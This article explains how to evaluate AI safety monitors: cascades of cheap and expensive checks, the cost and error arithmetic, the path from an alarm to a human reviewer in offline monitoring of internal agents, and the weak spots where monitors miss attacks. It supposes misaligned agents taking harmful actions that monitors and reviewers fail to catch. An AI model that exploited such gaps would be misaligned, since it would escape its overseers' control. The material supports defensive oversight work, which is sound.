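The paper describes a trade-off in which stronger monitors refuse more, but this holds only between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 was stronger than o4-mini and also refused less. Starting with o4-mini in both roles, replacing the monitor with GPT-5 raised defence success by 8.8 points, while replacing the guarded model with GPT-5 raised it by 3.6. In this setup, a developer who can afford only one upgrade would gain more by upgrading the monitor. The paper seems to group its detection scores by guarded model, so it gives no separate score for each of the three monitors to compare with these outcomes.

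It does give scores for each stage. With o4-mini as the guarded model, the check on research plans had an F1 score of 0.93, and the check on requests had 0.72. F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But adding the request check raised defence success by 12.7 points, and then adding the plan check raised it by only another 3.4. A later check can prevent only the harm that earlier checks have missed, so its value depends on what runs before it. Adding the checks in a different order would probably have changed the gain measured for each.

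### A cheap monitor in front of an expensive one

Running a large model on every action costs a lot, so developers often let a cheap monitor decide which cases the expensive one sees. A case is then blocked only if both stages object:

false-block rate = a₁ × a₂

false-pass rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

Here a₁ and m₁ are the false-block and false-pass rates of the first stage, which uses less compute than the second. The second stage's rates, a₂ and m₂, must be measured on the cases that the first stage flagged. Those cases are unusual, so the second stage's rates on ordinary test data can't be used instead.

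An evaluator can work out the slower stage's own rates from the published results for Claude Code's reviewer. That stage lowered false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, so it cleared about 95% of the legitimate actions it saw. Misses rose from 6.6% to 17%, so it also cleared about 11% of the harmful ones. More of the pipeline's misses therefore came from the slower stage than from the faster filter before it. The test was small, but this suggests that a better filter would not have helped much.

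The saving depends on how often the cheap stage raises an alarm. If the expensive stage costs 50 times as much as the cheap one and sees 8.5% of actions, the average cost per action is 1 + 0.085 × 50 = 5.25 times that of the cheap stage, or about a tenth of the cost of always using the expensive stage. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar arrangement in their newer filters for Claude, where the cheap stage is a probe on the model's internal activations. They report that their complete system needs about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that reads every exchange.

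The low-compute first stage limits how much harm the whole monitor can catch, because the high-compute second stage never checks what the first one passes. The first stage should therefore raise alarms readily and leave the second to clear the harmless cases. A developer who tunes the first stage to score best on its own will usually make it pass too much, because that score counts each false alarm as a lost task, when most only lead to some extra computation.

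### From the alarm to a human decision

AI companies use agents for much of their own research and engineering, and often check the agents' work only afterwards. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the process. A monitor reads transcripts of the agents' actions and flags suspicious ones. People then judge whether the flagged transcripts are concerning and choose a response. To test the monitors, companies write synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take.

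A harmful run leads to a useful response only if it gets through every step. With invented numbers for 1,000 harmful runs:

| Step | Share that gets through | Runs remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The company monitors this kind of use | 90% | 900 |
| The monitor flags the transcript | 90% | 810 |
| Later automatic filters keep the flag | 80% | 648 |
| The reviewer escalates it | 85% | 551 |
| Somebody acts in time to prevent the harm | 70% | 386 |

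The company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90% of attacks, even though the whole process would prevent harm in only 39% of harmful runs. Raising the monitor's catch rate from 90% to 99% would prevent harm in another 39 runs per 1,000, while raising the share of timely responses from 70% to 90% would prevent it in another 110. The company must measure each share on the runs that reached that step, so it could not use reviewers' results on randomly chosen attacks.

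GovAI knows of only two companies that have published anything about such monitoring, and neither gives enough information to fill in this table. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks get through later filters to a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this result means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

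Reviewers also remove false alarms, and the benefit can be large. In the earlier example, the strict monitor raised 4,091 alarms in 100,000 tasks, of which 95 were correct. If reviewers escalate 85% of the correct alarms and 2% of the false ones, they pass on about 81 correct alarms and 80 false ones. About half of the escalated alarms are then correct, compared with one in 43 before review. However, the reviewers also dismiss 14 harmful runs that the monitor caught, and they spend many hours reading.

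Those two percentages are hard to measure because reviewers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully. A company could mix synthetic attacks into the ordinary queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. It would also need to include false alarms, since a reviewer who escalated everything would otherwise look perfect.

The last row of the table depends on the kind of harm. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup a day later, but it can't recall a leaked secret, so an evaluator should measure the time between attack and detection separately for each kind.

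### Some systems are easier to monitor than others

A monitor's error rate also depends on how visible the guarded system's behaviour is. In tests by Wang and colleagues, WildGuard, which reads only the prompt, let through 35.2% of attacks with either chatbot behind it. Two monitors that read the guarded model's gradients did worse with Vicuna than with Llama-3. GradSafe let through 99.5% of attacks with Vicuna and 64.0% with Llama-3, and Gradient Cuff let through 57.2% and 26.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Vicuna's weaker safety training, which leaves fewer signs of danger inside the model. An operator therefore cannot assume that a monitor of this kind will have the same error rate with a different model.

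OpenAI researchers use the term monitorability for how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe, such as the model's written reasoning. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues found that longer written reasoning was generally easier to monitor. They also found that a developer could sometimes get similar ability and better monitorability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, though this takes more computation.

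Joint testing matters when a company is choosing which model to deploy. Suppose model X attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000, and the monitor misses 5% of these attempts. Model Y attempts harm half as often, but its reasoning is harder to follow, so the monitor misses 20%. In 100,000 tasks, five harmful attempts by X get past the monitor, and ten by Y do. Y would look better in a test of the models alone, but X would be safer to deploy if the attempts were equally damaging.

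### What a joint report should contain

GovAI recommends that companies report how much of their agents' output they monitor, how many synthetic attacks reach human review, how many of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It also asks companies to make the synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones. These recommendations cover the path of an alarm. A reader who wants to calculate the cost of the whole cascade also needs to know what the guarded system does with and without the monitor:

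| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Guarded system | Model version, tools, permissions and other safeguards, with its task completion and harm rates when no monitor runs |
| Monitor | Version, what it can see, when it acts, and whether it blocks, warns, rewrites or only records |
| Threshold | Its value, the data used to choose it, and whether the evaluator fixed it before the test |
| Test cases | Number and source of each kind of case, and whether attackers could adapt to the monitor |
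| Harmful cases | Joint counts of passed and blocked cases that did and did not end in harm, by type and severity |
| Legitimate cases | Joint counts of passed and blocked tasks that the system would and would not have completed |
| After an alarm | Retries, revised plans and their final results |
| Human review | Share of cases monitored, share reaching a person, reviewers' decisions on real and false alarms, and time to response |
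| Prices and priors | Assumed frequency of each kind of case, cost of each error, who bears it, and how the ranking changes over a plausible range |
| Uncertainty | Number of separate tasks and repeated runs, with intervals for the joint rates |

If the evaluator can't safely run the guarded system on cases the monitor would have blocked, the report should mark the downstream harm rate as an estimate and give the range of rates for which the recommended monitor is still the best choice.
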